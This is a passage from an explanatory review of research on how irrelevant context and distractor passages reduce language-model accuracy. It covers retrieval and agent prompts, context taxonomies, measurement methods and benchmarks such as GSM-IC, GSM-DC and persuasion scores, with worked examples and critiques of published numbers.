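# How irrelevant context misleads language models, and how relevance and completeness shape their reliance on context

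## Irrelevant context and how reliance on it is measured

A large language model answers a question by continuing a text called the prompt. The prompt contains the question and usually some instructions. Everything else in it, such as search results, an earlier conversation or the contents of a file, is context. Context often helps because it can supply a fact that the model never learned or one that has changed since its training. But models answer worse when the prompt contains irrelevant context, which is context that gives no evidence about the answer. A piece of irrelevant context that an experimenter or a search system has put into the prompt is called a distractor. Models may also follow one of two conflicting passages for reasons that have little to do with which is true.

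The problem is older than large language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs and cut the average score of sixteen question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. People lost only about 3 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the same pool. The review *Word problems* reports that extra information also lowers students' accuracy in arithmetic, because students believe they should use every number, although *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found no significant effect of irrelevant numbers in grades 3 to 6.

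### Why prompts carry so much unneeded text

The average prompt sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, grew about fourfold, from 1,500 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read text) to over 6,000 (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025, *State of AI*). Programming drove most of the growth, with requests that routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens. The study's records held no prompt text, so it could not measure how much of that text the models needed.

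Agents account for much of the bulk. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a file reader or a search engine, reads the output and chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists what accumulates in the context, including system instructions, tool descriptions, external data and the message history. It accumulates because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, has to resend the whole history at every step. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted about 4,100 tokens of system prompt and 8,700 tokens of tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before any work begins. Sessions in two public collections of real use averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens.

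Most of this context is tool output. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that tool outputs made up over 85% of the content tokens by the end of a run in search agents built on recent Qwen models. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that they were also the largest share, and a growing one, in real user sessions with systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

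Park and colleagues measured how much agents used the output they received in benchmark runs. They counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a file path or a number. By that rule, agents used 27% of the tokens and made no use of 36% of the outputs. The rule probably undercounts, since an agent can learn from a file that it contains nothing worth repeating. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) includes a manual review of 100 runs of a leading coding agent, nearly all of which began with a clearly wasteful list of every file in the project, including cache files. Other text may be useful at first but unnecessary later, and Anthropic asks why an agent would ever need to see the raw result of an old tool call again.

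Earlier parts of a conversation can also become irrelevant context. When a user moves from holiday plans to a tax question, the holiday plans stay in the prompt. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) treat such history, along with wrong search results and faulty tool outputs, as normal in deployed systems, and criticize standard benchmarks for leaving them out.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

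Search is the best-studied source of distractors. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) describes how this search usually works. A retriever converts the question and every passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It scores each passage by multiplying the passage's list with the question's list entry by entry and adding up the products. The passages with the highest scores go into the prompt.

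This procedure does not check whether a passage contains the answer. A system set to retrieve five passages gets five, even if all of them are poor. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what colour Napoleon's horse was and gets a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse.

The passages are fragments of articles. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave RAG its name, split each article in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word blocks, about 21 million in all, often cutting in the middle of a sentence. Newer collections preserve more of the text's structure. *MIRAGE* (2025) uses 330-token chunks and respects sentence boundaries, and *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026), which refers to 100-word passages as "legacy", uses longer snippets that keep page titles and section structure where possible. But Cuconasu and colleagues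 used the 100-word blocks, as did other experiments from the same years, which matters when applying their results to present systems.

### Five classes of context

Context can be helpful or useless in different ways. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) groups the distinctions made in earlier work into five classes and illustrates them with one unfinished sentence, "The capital of Germany is ...".

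| Class | Text placed before the question | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | The correct answer |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | A false answer to the same question |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | The same relation for another country |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A coherent statement about something else |
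| Random | "Calculator." | A stray word that states nothing |

The fourth label is narrower than the everyday meaning of "irrelevant". Like the sentence about computers, the sentence about France and the word "Calculator" give no evidence about Germany's capital, so the last three classes are all irrelevant context in the broad sense. They can still affect the model differently. Kukreja and colleagues found that the sentence about France raised the model's raw score for "Berlin", while the one about computers lowered it. The Munich sentence, by contrast, gives false evidence about the capital.

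The same label can also mean different things in different papers. A "random document" in Cuconasu and colleagues is a whole Wikipedia passage drawn by chance, which Kukreja and colleagues would class as irrelevant. Two results about "random" context may therefore concern different kinds of text. A hard negative is a distractor that shares the question's topic and vocabulary but does not contain the answer, like the passage on Joséphine's horse. Some hard negatives that retrievers often return have no obvious place in the five classes. For example, "Germany borders nine countries" names the right country, so it is not irrelevant as Kukreja and colleagues define the class, but it contains nothing about capitals, so it is not related either.

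### Relevance, similarity and sufficiency

A passage is relevant if it helps to answer the question. Relevance is hard to compute, so researchers often use text similarity instead, which is the overlap in words or meaning between the passage and the question. Cuconasu and colleagues describe the retriever's similarity score as a measure of relevance. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), a study of how models choose between conflicting passages, also treats similarity as reflecting relevance.

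The running example shows how much the two can differ. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "The capital of Germany is" has five words. The false sentence about Munich contains all five and adds one, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The sentence about Paris scores 4/7, or 0.57. The true sentence, "Germany's capital city is Berlin", scores only 3/7, or 0.43, even if "Germany's" is counted as "Germany". Ranking by similarity therefore puts the false answer first and the correct one behind a sentence about another country. BERTScore, another common measure, compares vectors that represent words in their context, so it can score a paraphrase highly, but it does not measure whether a sentence is true.

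*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer need not be true, so the Munich sentence is sufficient. This makes the definition practical, because a deployed system can judge whether the context settles the question without having the correct answer.

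A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. "Germany's capital lies on the river Spree" is useful to a reader who knows which city that is, but it does not tell anyone else what the capital is. In a subtler example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Sufficiency is also a property of the whole context, while relevance is a property of each passage. The Berlin sentence and the Munich sentence are each sufficient alone, but together they contradict each other, so the context is insufficient unless something else in the prompt resolves the contradiction.

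Many experiments use a shortcut here too, checking only whether the passage contains the text of the correct answer. Joren and colleagues compared that test with human labels on 115 difficult examples and found 81% agreement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, agreed with the labels in 93% of cases when given a written definition and one worked example but not the correct answer.

### Complete sentences and complete thoughts

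Cutting an article into blocks can damage a passage in two ways. Take an invented one:

> Tarnmouth closed its harbour in 1904 for two reasons. Silt had blocked the channel. The railway had also taken the grain trade.

Suppose a retrieval system cuts it by word count:

> Tarnmouth closed its harbour in 1904 for two reasons. Silt had blocked the

The last sentence is broken, so the passage lacks sentence completeness, which requires a passage to begin and end at sentence boundaries. Now move the cut by one word:

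> Tarnmouth closed its harbour in 1904 for two reasons. Silt had blocked the channel.

Every sentence in the passage is whole, but the passage refers to two reasons and gives only one. It therefore lacks semantic completeness, meaning that it leaves its line of thought unfinished. A splitter that respects sentence boundaries, like the one behind *MIRAGE*, avoids broken sentences but may still produce semantically incomplete passages. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tests the two kinds of completeness separately and finds that semantic completeness has a much larger effect on which passage a model follows.

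Sufficiency is different from both kinds of completeness. Both fragments are sufficient to answer when the harbour closed, but not why it closed.

### Four ways to measure the effect

Researchers most often measure the effect of irrelevant context as a fall in accuracy, asking the same questions with and without a distractor and comparing the share of correct answers. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many versions of each arithmetic problem, each with a different irrelevant sentence. Their micro accuracy is the share of all versions that a model solves, and their macro accuracy is the share of problems for which it solves every version. If each problem has ten versions and the model fails exactly one of each ten, micro accuracy is 90% and macro accuracy is zero. They also divide either figure by the model's accuracy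 on the original problems, so that a model that is weak at arithmetic does not look distractible for that reason alone.

The size of a reported drop also depends on how scores are averaged across tasks. Lee and colleagues report that hard negatives lowered the average score of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 81% over eleven tests. They used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell by 45%, from about 48 to 27, which is still a large loss.

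Accuracy also depends on how answers are marked. Cuconasu and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains one of the listed answers, so, as they acknowledge, a correct date in another format can be marked wrong. More importantly, accuracy does not show where an answer came from. A model that answers "Berlin" after reading the golden sentence may have taken it from the sentence or from its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training).

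To find the origin of an answer, researchers can put two conflicting passages in a prompt and count the share of answers taken from each. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* first records what a model answers with each passage alone, then supplies both and checks which of the two answers comes back. One of its passages comes from Wikipedia and the other from a language model, and it sums up the result as

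DiffGR = (G − R) / (G + R)

where G is the share of answers that match the generated passage and R the share that match the retrieved one. If 70 answers in 100 follow the generated passage, 20 follow the retrieved passage and 10 follow neither, DiffGR is 50/90, or about 0.56. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated text, and −1 that it always follows the retrieved text.

DiffGR excludes the ten answers that match neither passage. It would be the same if the counts were 7 and 2, with 91 answers matching neither. The paper reports that such answers were too few to affect its conclusions, but they could be more common in another experiment. The method also needs questions on which the two passages lead to different answers and exactly one is right. Only about a fifth of the original questions met these conditions, so the result describes behaviour when passages conflict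 and is little evidence about the other questions. An answer that matches a passage may also have come from the model's training.

Models can also fail by answering when the context does not contain the answer, which is measured by how often they answer instead of saying that it is missing. Joren and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, separately for sufficient and insufficient context. The abstention rate is not enough on its own, because a model that declined every question would look perfectly cautious. It is also not obvious when a model should abstain. The leading models in their study still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, sometimes from parametric knowledge and perhaps sometimes by a good guess. A student revising for a quiz probably wants those answers, but a company that needs its assistant to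 stick to the company's own documents may not.

The most fine-grained measurement uses the probability of the answer. Before a model produces the next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers can compare the correct token's score with and without the context. If the context lowers the probability of the correct token, "Berlin", from 90% to 60%, "Berlin" is still the most likely token, so accuracy stays the same even though the context had an effect.

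But an answer's probability can fall either because its own logit falls or because another answer's logit rises. If only two candidates matter, "Berlin" with a logit of 5 and "Munich" with a logit of 2, the probability of "Berlin" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), about 95%. If some context raises the logit of "Munich" to 5, the probability of "Berlin" falls to 50%, although its own logit has not changed. Kukreja and colleagues therefore track the logit as well as the probability. Both measures require access to the model's scores, which companies often withhold for their strongest systems. They also suit questions with a one-word answer far better than a page of reasoning, where a distractor may mislead the model many steps before the answer appears.

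## Adding an irrelevant statement to a reasoning problem

In the simplest experiments on irrelevant context, researchers take a problem that the model can solve and add a statement that doesn't change the answer. The rest of the problem stays the same, so if the model fails more often, the added statement is probably the reason. Arithmetic and logic problems suit this design because researchers can check that the statement is irrelevant. This is harder with history questions, where almost any document might contain a clue.

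### One extra sentence

Shi and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They started from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She needs 13 tickets, so she has to buy 8 more.

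They then inserted one sentence just before the question and varied its topic, the person in it and its number. The sentence could be on the problem's topic, such as how many kilometres someone rides to the bus station every day, or off it, such as someone's shoe size. The person could be linked to someone in the problem, like Jeanne's neighbour, or be a stranger called Ada. The number could be similar in size to those in the problem (within a factor of ten of at least one of them) or very different.

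Combining these options gave 58,052 variants. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the answers. To limit costs, they tested models on a random sample of 4,000, or about 40 variants of each problem.

Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now many generations old. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a worked example so that it writes out its steps before answering. The model solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the variants (its micro accuracy). It solved every sampled variant for only 6 of the 100 problems, a macro accuracy of 6.0%.

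Macro accuracy is so much lower because it requires a model to solve all forty variants of a problem. If a model solves 95% of a problem's variants and its failures are independent, its chance of solving all forty is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. Suppose it solves 95% of the variants for 47 of 100 problems and 52% for the other 53. Its average accuracy is then 0.47 × 95% + 0.53 × 52%, or about 72%, but it can expect to solve every variant of only about six problems (0.13 × 47).

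The real pattern of failures was surely messier than this, but the failures must have been spread unevenly across problems. If every problem had the same 72.4% success rate, the chance of solving all forty variants of a problem would be about 1 in 400,000. The 6.0% also depends on the number of variants, and would probably have been lower with a hundred per problem instead of forty.

The fall from 95.0% to 72.4% may overstate the harm. Shi and colleagues chose problems that a model had already solved, and the same prompt yielded correct answers on only 60.3% of a wider set of GSM8K problems. Some of the 100 chosen problems were presumably solved by luck, and any change of wording might have turned those successes into failures. The study did not test a harmless rewording of each problem, which would have shown how often this happens.

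Comparisons between kinds of added sentence are more reliable because all the variants come from the same 100 problems. The table shows the percentage of variants solved with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Person linked to the problem | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Unconnected person | 76.6 | 68.1 |
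| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 67.2 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 69.6 |

Topic mattered most, with a gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences of almost 18 points for the first model and 10 for the second. Neither kind helps find the answer, so they differ in similarity to the problem but not in relevance. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlap in vocabulary matters. This fits the example, where the sentence about the bus station apparently counts as on-topic for a fairground problem because both involve rides. The choice of person made a clear difference to only one model, and the size of the number made little difference to either.

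The models often made mistakes by using the extra number. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. When prompted to split the problem into parts, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and arrived at $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour and didn't use the 10, but it still answered $96 because it counted one bar a month.

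### More distractors

GSM-IC adds only one sentence to each problem, so it does not show what happens as irrelevant material accumulates. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark built with a program that generates problems with a chosen number of distractors.

The program represents each problem as a graph, in which each point is a quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first is used to calculate the second. The program picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then attaches extra ones. An extra quantity may be calculated from those in the chain but is never used to calculate them, so it cannot change the answer. Finally, the program turns the quantities into sentences and shuffles the sentences.

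In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4. The task is to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus, which is four times the number of Zion Markets in the Science Park. That would be 16, but the benchmark avoids large numbers by keeping only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on another campus. Another sets the number of seafood supermarkets equal to the sum of all three quantities in the calculation, which looks like the next step but isn't needed for the answer.

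A second program scores the model's written solution in three ways. Path accuracy requires the solution to include every quantity it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct. The third score depends only on the final answer.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems of two to five steps, with 1 to 15 distractors and 100 problems for each combination. All six got worse as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

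Step accuracy gives no credit to a solution with even one faulty line, so GPT-4.1's 98% failure rate overstates how often its final answer was wrong. Accuracy on final answers also declined but stayed higher. The strict marking probably explains why both models already failed most problems with one distractor. It does not explain the further decline as more distractors were added. Some of that decline may be due to length, since each distractor also makes the problem longer.

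The paper also reports that distractors do more damage in problems with more steps, but its numbers for this claim are inconsistent. It models the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and gives Grok-3-Beta a δ of 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, between one distractor and fifteen. Grok-3-Beta's error rate was 57% with one distractor, so it would rise above 200%, which is impossible. The actual rise to 81% implies an exponent of about 0.13. The published exponents may come from one of the other two scores.

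Distractors can lead a model to follow the wrong reasoning path or make arithmetic errors. The best evidence on which is more common comes from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained on problems without distractors and then tested on problems with them. On problems of up to 15 steps, the model followed the right path 41.3% of the time and also got all the arithmetic right 35.9% of the time. So about 59% of its solutions went wrong in choosing quantities, and only about 5% went wrong in the arithmetic alone.

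After the model was trained on problems with distractors, the share of its solutions with purely arithmetical errors fell to 1.5%. Yang and colleagues infer that irrelevant context disrupts arithmetic as well as the choice of reasoning path. This is plausible, but the evidence compares two kinds of training in only one very small model.

### GSM-NoOp and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-NoOp in 2024. It adds a clause that seems relevant to the calculation but isn't. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher recount in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) that this lowered accuracy by up to 65% in the leading models of the time. GSM-NoOp is part of the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, whose main section changes only the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell there too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that language models lack genuine reasoning.

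Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) dispute the evidence from the main section in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They retested 20 of the original 25 models, using a method that treats the 50 variants of each problem as related. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases.

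This critique does not cover GSM-NoOp, because Długosz and colleagues did not examine its irrelevant clauses. But their point about related variants also applies to GSM-IC, whose 4,000 test items come from only 100 problems and so provide much less evidence than 4,000 separate problems would.

### Longer reasoning

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found cases where this made models handle distractors worse, even though it gives them more opportunity to notice that a statement is irrelevant.

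The questions were easy enough for a small child, and the answer was always 2. A prompt might begin with the statement that you have an apple and an orange and end with the question of how many fruits you have. One to five distractors separated the statement from the question. These were either mathematical statements, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the model's reasoning in two ways. In one set of tests, they gave the model a reasoning budget. In the other, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

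Claude Opus 4 got almost everything right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and, when it had a reasoning budget, to about 80% with code distractors. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect with mathematical distractors. It did worse overall with code distractors, but a larger budget improved its accuracy.

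The budget tests are better evidence that length causes errors, because a model that chooses its own length may reason for longer because it has already made a mistake. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell steeply only when it chose its own length, so its longer reasoning may have been a result of errors rather than their cause. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both conditions.

Gema and colleagues also tried remarks about language model alignment, cognitive biases and the philosophy of perception, but these never lowered accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points. They suggest that models can recognize a distractor as irrelevant when it comes from a field unrelated to the task. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit their results for the Python code, which did a lot of damage even though they describe it as out-of-domain too.

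Another possibility is that probabilities and code give the model something to work out, unlike a remark about philosophy. A number alone does not seem to be enough, since one of the harmless distractors stated that 90% of models agree with a user who believes the total is 4.

Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on GSM-IC either. Gema and colleagues selected its hardest variants, in which the added sentence was on topic, mentioned people linked to those in the problem, and used numbers of similar size. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 remained highly accurate at every reasoning length tested, though their reasoning on these problems was also short, at under 1,000 tokens. A single irrelevant sentence like those in GSM-IC therefore seems to be a minor problem for reasoning models from 2025, although harder distractors could still mislead some of them. Lee and colleagues also examined reasoning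 length, using more realistic material described in a later section.

### Distractors in images

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to models that read both images and text. They took questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images from existing tests and added something true but irrelevant to each image. Human checkers kept 506 examples in which the addition was plausible and didn't change the answer.

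The study compares base models with versions that their developers or other researchers trained to reason at length. The second through sixth models in the table are versions of the base model in the first row, and the two Qwen3-VL models form a separate pair. The last column gives the share of responses that mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Accuracy on original image | Accuracy with distractor | Mentions distractor |
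|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 19.0% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 25.1% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 21.9% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 31.4% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 19.0% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 18.4% |

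All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models. But when Sun and colleagues degraded the same 506 images with effects such as blur and noise, the reasoning versions held up about as well as the base models, and on average slightly better. Their larger losses were therefore not due to a general weakness with altered images.

Five of the six reasoning versions also mentioned the distractor more often than the base model did, and Vision-R1 mentioned it equally often. However, mentioning a distractor is not the same as being misled by it, since a response may bring it up in order to dismiss it. Vision-R1 lost 11 points while its base model lost 6, even though they mentioned distractors at the same rate. Qwen3-VL Instruct mentioned distractors about twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL but lost only about 1 point.

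GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. This is consistent with distractors entering the reasoning and leading to errors, although a model might also mention more of the image when a problem is hard for other reasons.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, added visual and textual distractions to science questions and found that the textual ones generally did more harm. The reasoning model o4-mini was among the more robust models.

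### Irrelevant rules in a logic problem

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) presents a benchmark that increases the number of distractors much further. Sixteen open-weight models were given a four-step deduction (if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to E) and had to say whether E is true, given that A is. The actual prompts used random labels instead of these letters and mixed in 1 to 128 irrelevant rules about other labels.

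Most models handled the irrelevant rules well. Some small ones, including Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, as did three larger models with 20 to 27 billion parameters. Three other small models fell to 80% with 128 rules. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 90% with 32 rules, and deepseek-r1:14b, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64. Islam and colleagues stopped testing a model once it scored below 95%, so they did not test these two with 128.

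Each setting had only 20 trials, so the 65% stands for 13 correct answers. By the paper's confidence-interval method, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. One of the seven failures was a response the marking program could not read.

The perfect scores also call for caution, because the correct answer in this part of the benchmark is always "True". A model that answered "True" to everything would score 100% without following the deduction. This is a concern for all seven models without special training in reasoning. They scored zero or almost zero on another part of the benchmark, where the rules contradict each other and the expected answer is "Indeterminate", usually because they answered "True".

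Two differences may explain why 128 distractors have so little effect here when 15 had a large effect in GSM-DC. First, the irrelevant rules in the logic problem share no labels with the deduction, so a model can follow the deduction by matching one label to the next. Distractors in GSM-DC reuse the names of the shops and places in the problem, and some are built from quantities that the model needs. Second, GSM-DC scores every line of the working, while the logic benchmark scores only one word.

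No scores on these tests seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026. The logic benchmark covers only open-weight models, and the newest closed model in the studies above is GPT-5. This delay is common in academic research. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 survey of published evaluations, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 were still the most common main models in papers from early 2026. Newer models probably do better on simple added sentences, given how well the 2025 reasoning models handled GSM-IC. There is less evidence for predicting how they handle distractors designed to mislead.

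### The expectation that every detail matters

School problems rarely include information that the solver doesn't need. Shi and colleagues say the same of most benchmarks, which they compare to exams. A model trained on many such problems may learn to treat every sentence as part of the calculation, a mistake students also make. If this fully explains the errors, models are misapplying an approach that works on most school problems, and they might do much better with search results or a long email, where people don't expect every line to matter.

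Some of the outputs that Gema and colleagues collected support this explanation. In one prompt, Claude Opus 4 was told that it had a board game and a video game. The prompt also included a 13% probability that they were imported, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a friend's opinion that the total was probably even and very unlikely to exceed 38. Without reasoning, the model answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it considered 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages because it thought such precise figures might be clues. It also treated the word "calculate" as a sign that the problem needed more than counting. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

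The friend's opinions bear on the number of games, so they are not strictly irrelevant, but they don't help anyone who has read the first sentence.

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models often tried to solve the famous puzzle. When they had a reasoning budget, adding more distractors tended to make them more accurate, most clearly for o3, probably because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize. This result is hard to explain by clutter alone, but it makes sense if models respond to the type of problem they appear to be facing.

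Other results suggest that the expectation explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues told the model that it could ignore irrelevant information, which should have removed much of the reason to use every sentence. Accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, still far below the 95.0% on the original problems. The instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss, both for this model and for text-davinci-003. A habit from training may persist despite the instruction, so the expectation could account for more than a quarter of the loss.

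The errors themselves support the same conclusion. An exam candidate might try to use a neighbour's bus journey in a problem about rides, but probably not a stranger's shoe size. Yet accuracy with off-topic sentences was only 80.7%, although the way Shi and colleagues chose the problems may explain some of that gap. The $96 answer to the soap problem also did not use the extra number, so the sentence about the neighbour seems to have disrupted the calculation without becoming part of it.

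Chatziveroglou and colleagues instead encouraged models to use the irrelevant material. They added Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles after GSM8K problems and introduced them as context that the model might find useful. GPT-4o's score fell by the equivalent of 35 problems out of 56, while the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by the equivalent of only 2. The documents filled up to 90% of the space available for the prompt, so their length may have contributed more to GPT-4o's failures than the misleading introduction did.

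A fairer test would put the same problem, with the same extra sentence, in an exam paper and in an equally long email from a colleague. The expectation would explain the errors if models failed only on the exam paper, but not if they failed equally often on the email.

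## How relevance changes the weight a model gives a passage

An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem should not change the answer, but a passage that bears on the question often should, at least when it contains something the model did not know. Researchers who study such passages therefore measure how much a passage changes a model's answer and which of its properties increase that effect. Relevance is usually among the most influential properties, but researchers define it in different ways, and some of their measures would also give a high score to a passage that merely repeats the question.

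### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two scores. The persuasion score measures how much one context changes a model's answers to a question about an entity, such as a country or a person. The susceptibility score measures how easily contexts in general change its answers about that entity.

ψ(c, q(e)) = I(C = c; A | q(E) = q(e)) = Σ p(a | c, q(e)) log [p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))], summed over answers a

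χ(q(e)) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q(e)) = I(C; A | q(E) = q(e)), summed over contexts c

Here ψ is the persuasion score, χ is the susceptibility score, q is a question template, e is an entity, and q(e) is the question with the entity filled in. The random variables C, A and E are the context, answer and entity, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The model gives answer a the probability p(a | c, q(e)) after reading context c and the question. The average of that probability over all contexts is p(a | q(e)), and p(c) is the probability of each context. With natural logarithms, both scores are in nats.

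Take the question "Is Berlin the capital of Germany?", with invented numbers and ten equally likely contexts. Nine are sentences about the capitals of other countries, and after any of them the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%. The tenth is "The capital of Germany is Munich", after which "yes" gets only 20%. The average probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for "no". The persuasion score of the Munich sentence is therefore

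0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.83) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.17) ≈ 0.95 nats.

The same calculation gives about 0.02 for each of the other nine sentences. Germany's susceptibility score for this question is the average over all ten, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.11.

The nine sentences score slightly above zero even if the model would also have given "yes" 90% with no context, because the formula compares each context with the average over contexts. The scores also don't show which way a context moves the model, so a sentence that made it surer of Berlin would have a positive persuasion score too. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) proposed a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model's answers toward a chosen target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of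 probabilities into another.

### Which contexts moved the models

Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These open models are now several generations old. The tests covered 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language. For each relation, the researchers took 50 real and 50 invented entities and filled in templates to make six contexts per entity, or 600 in total. Some contexts stated an answer plainly, some added a word like "definitely", and some denied the answer.

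A context counted as relevant if it mentioned the entity in the question. Depending on the model, relevant contexts had significantly higher persuasion scores than irrelevant ones for 95% to 100% of the open questions and 83% to 100% of the yes/no questions. The difference tended to be larger in larger models.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because all 600 contexts were about countries' capitals. Any context that named the right country also stated or denied something about its capital, while the irrelevant ones made claims about other countries' capitals, like the sentence about Paris in the five classes of context. The models therefore responded more to contexts that contained evidence, as they should. The experiment does not show how they would respond to a passage that names the right country but does not mention its capital.

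Assertive wording made contexts more persuasive for most yes/no questions but for few open ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the word "definitely" may simply make the answer "yes" more likely. Denials scored differently from plain statements on most questions, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

The results for yes/no questions need some caution because the persuasion score works less well for them. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts had higher scores when the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched to the answer they gave than when it didn't. They found a significant difference for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes/no questions.

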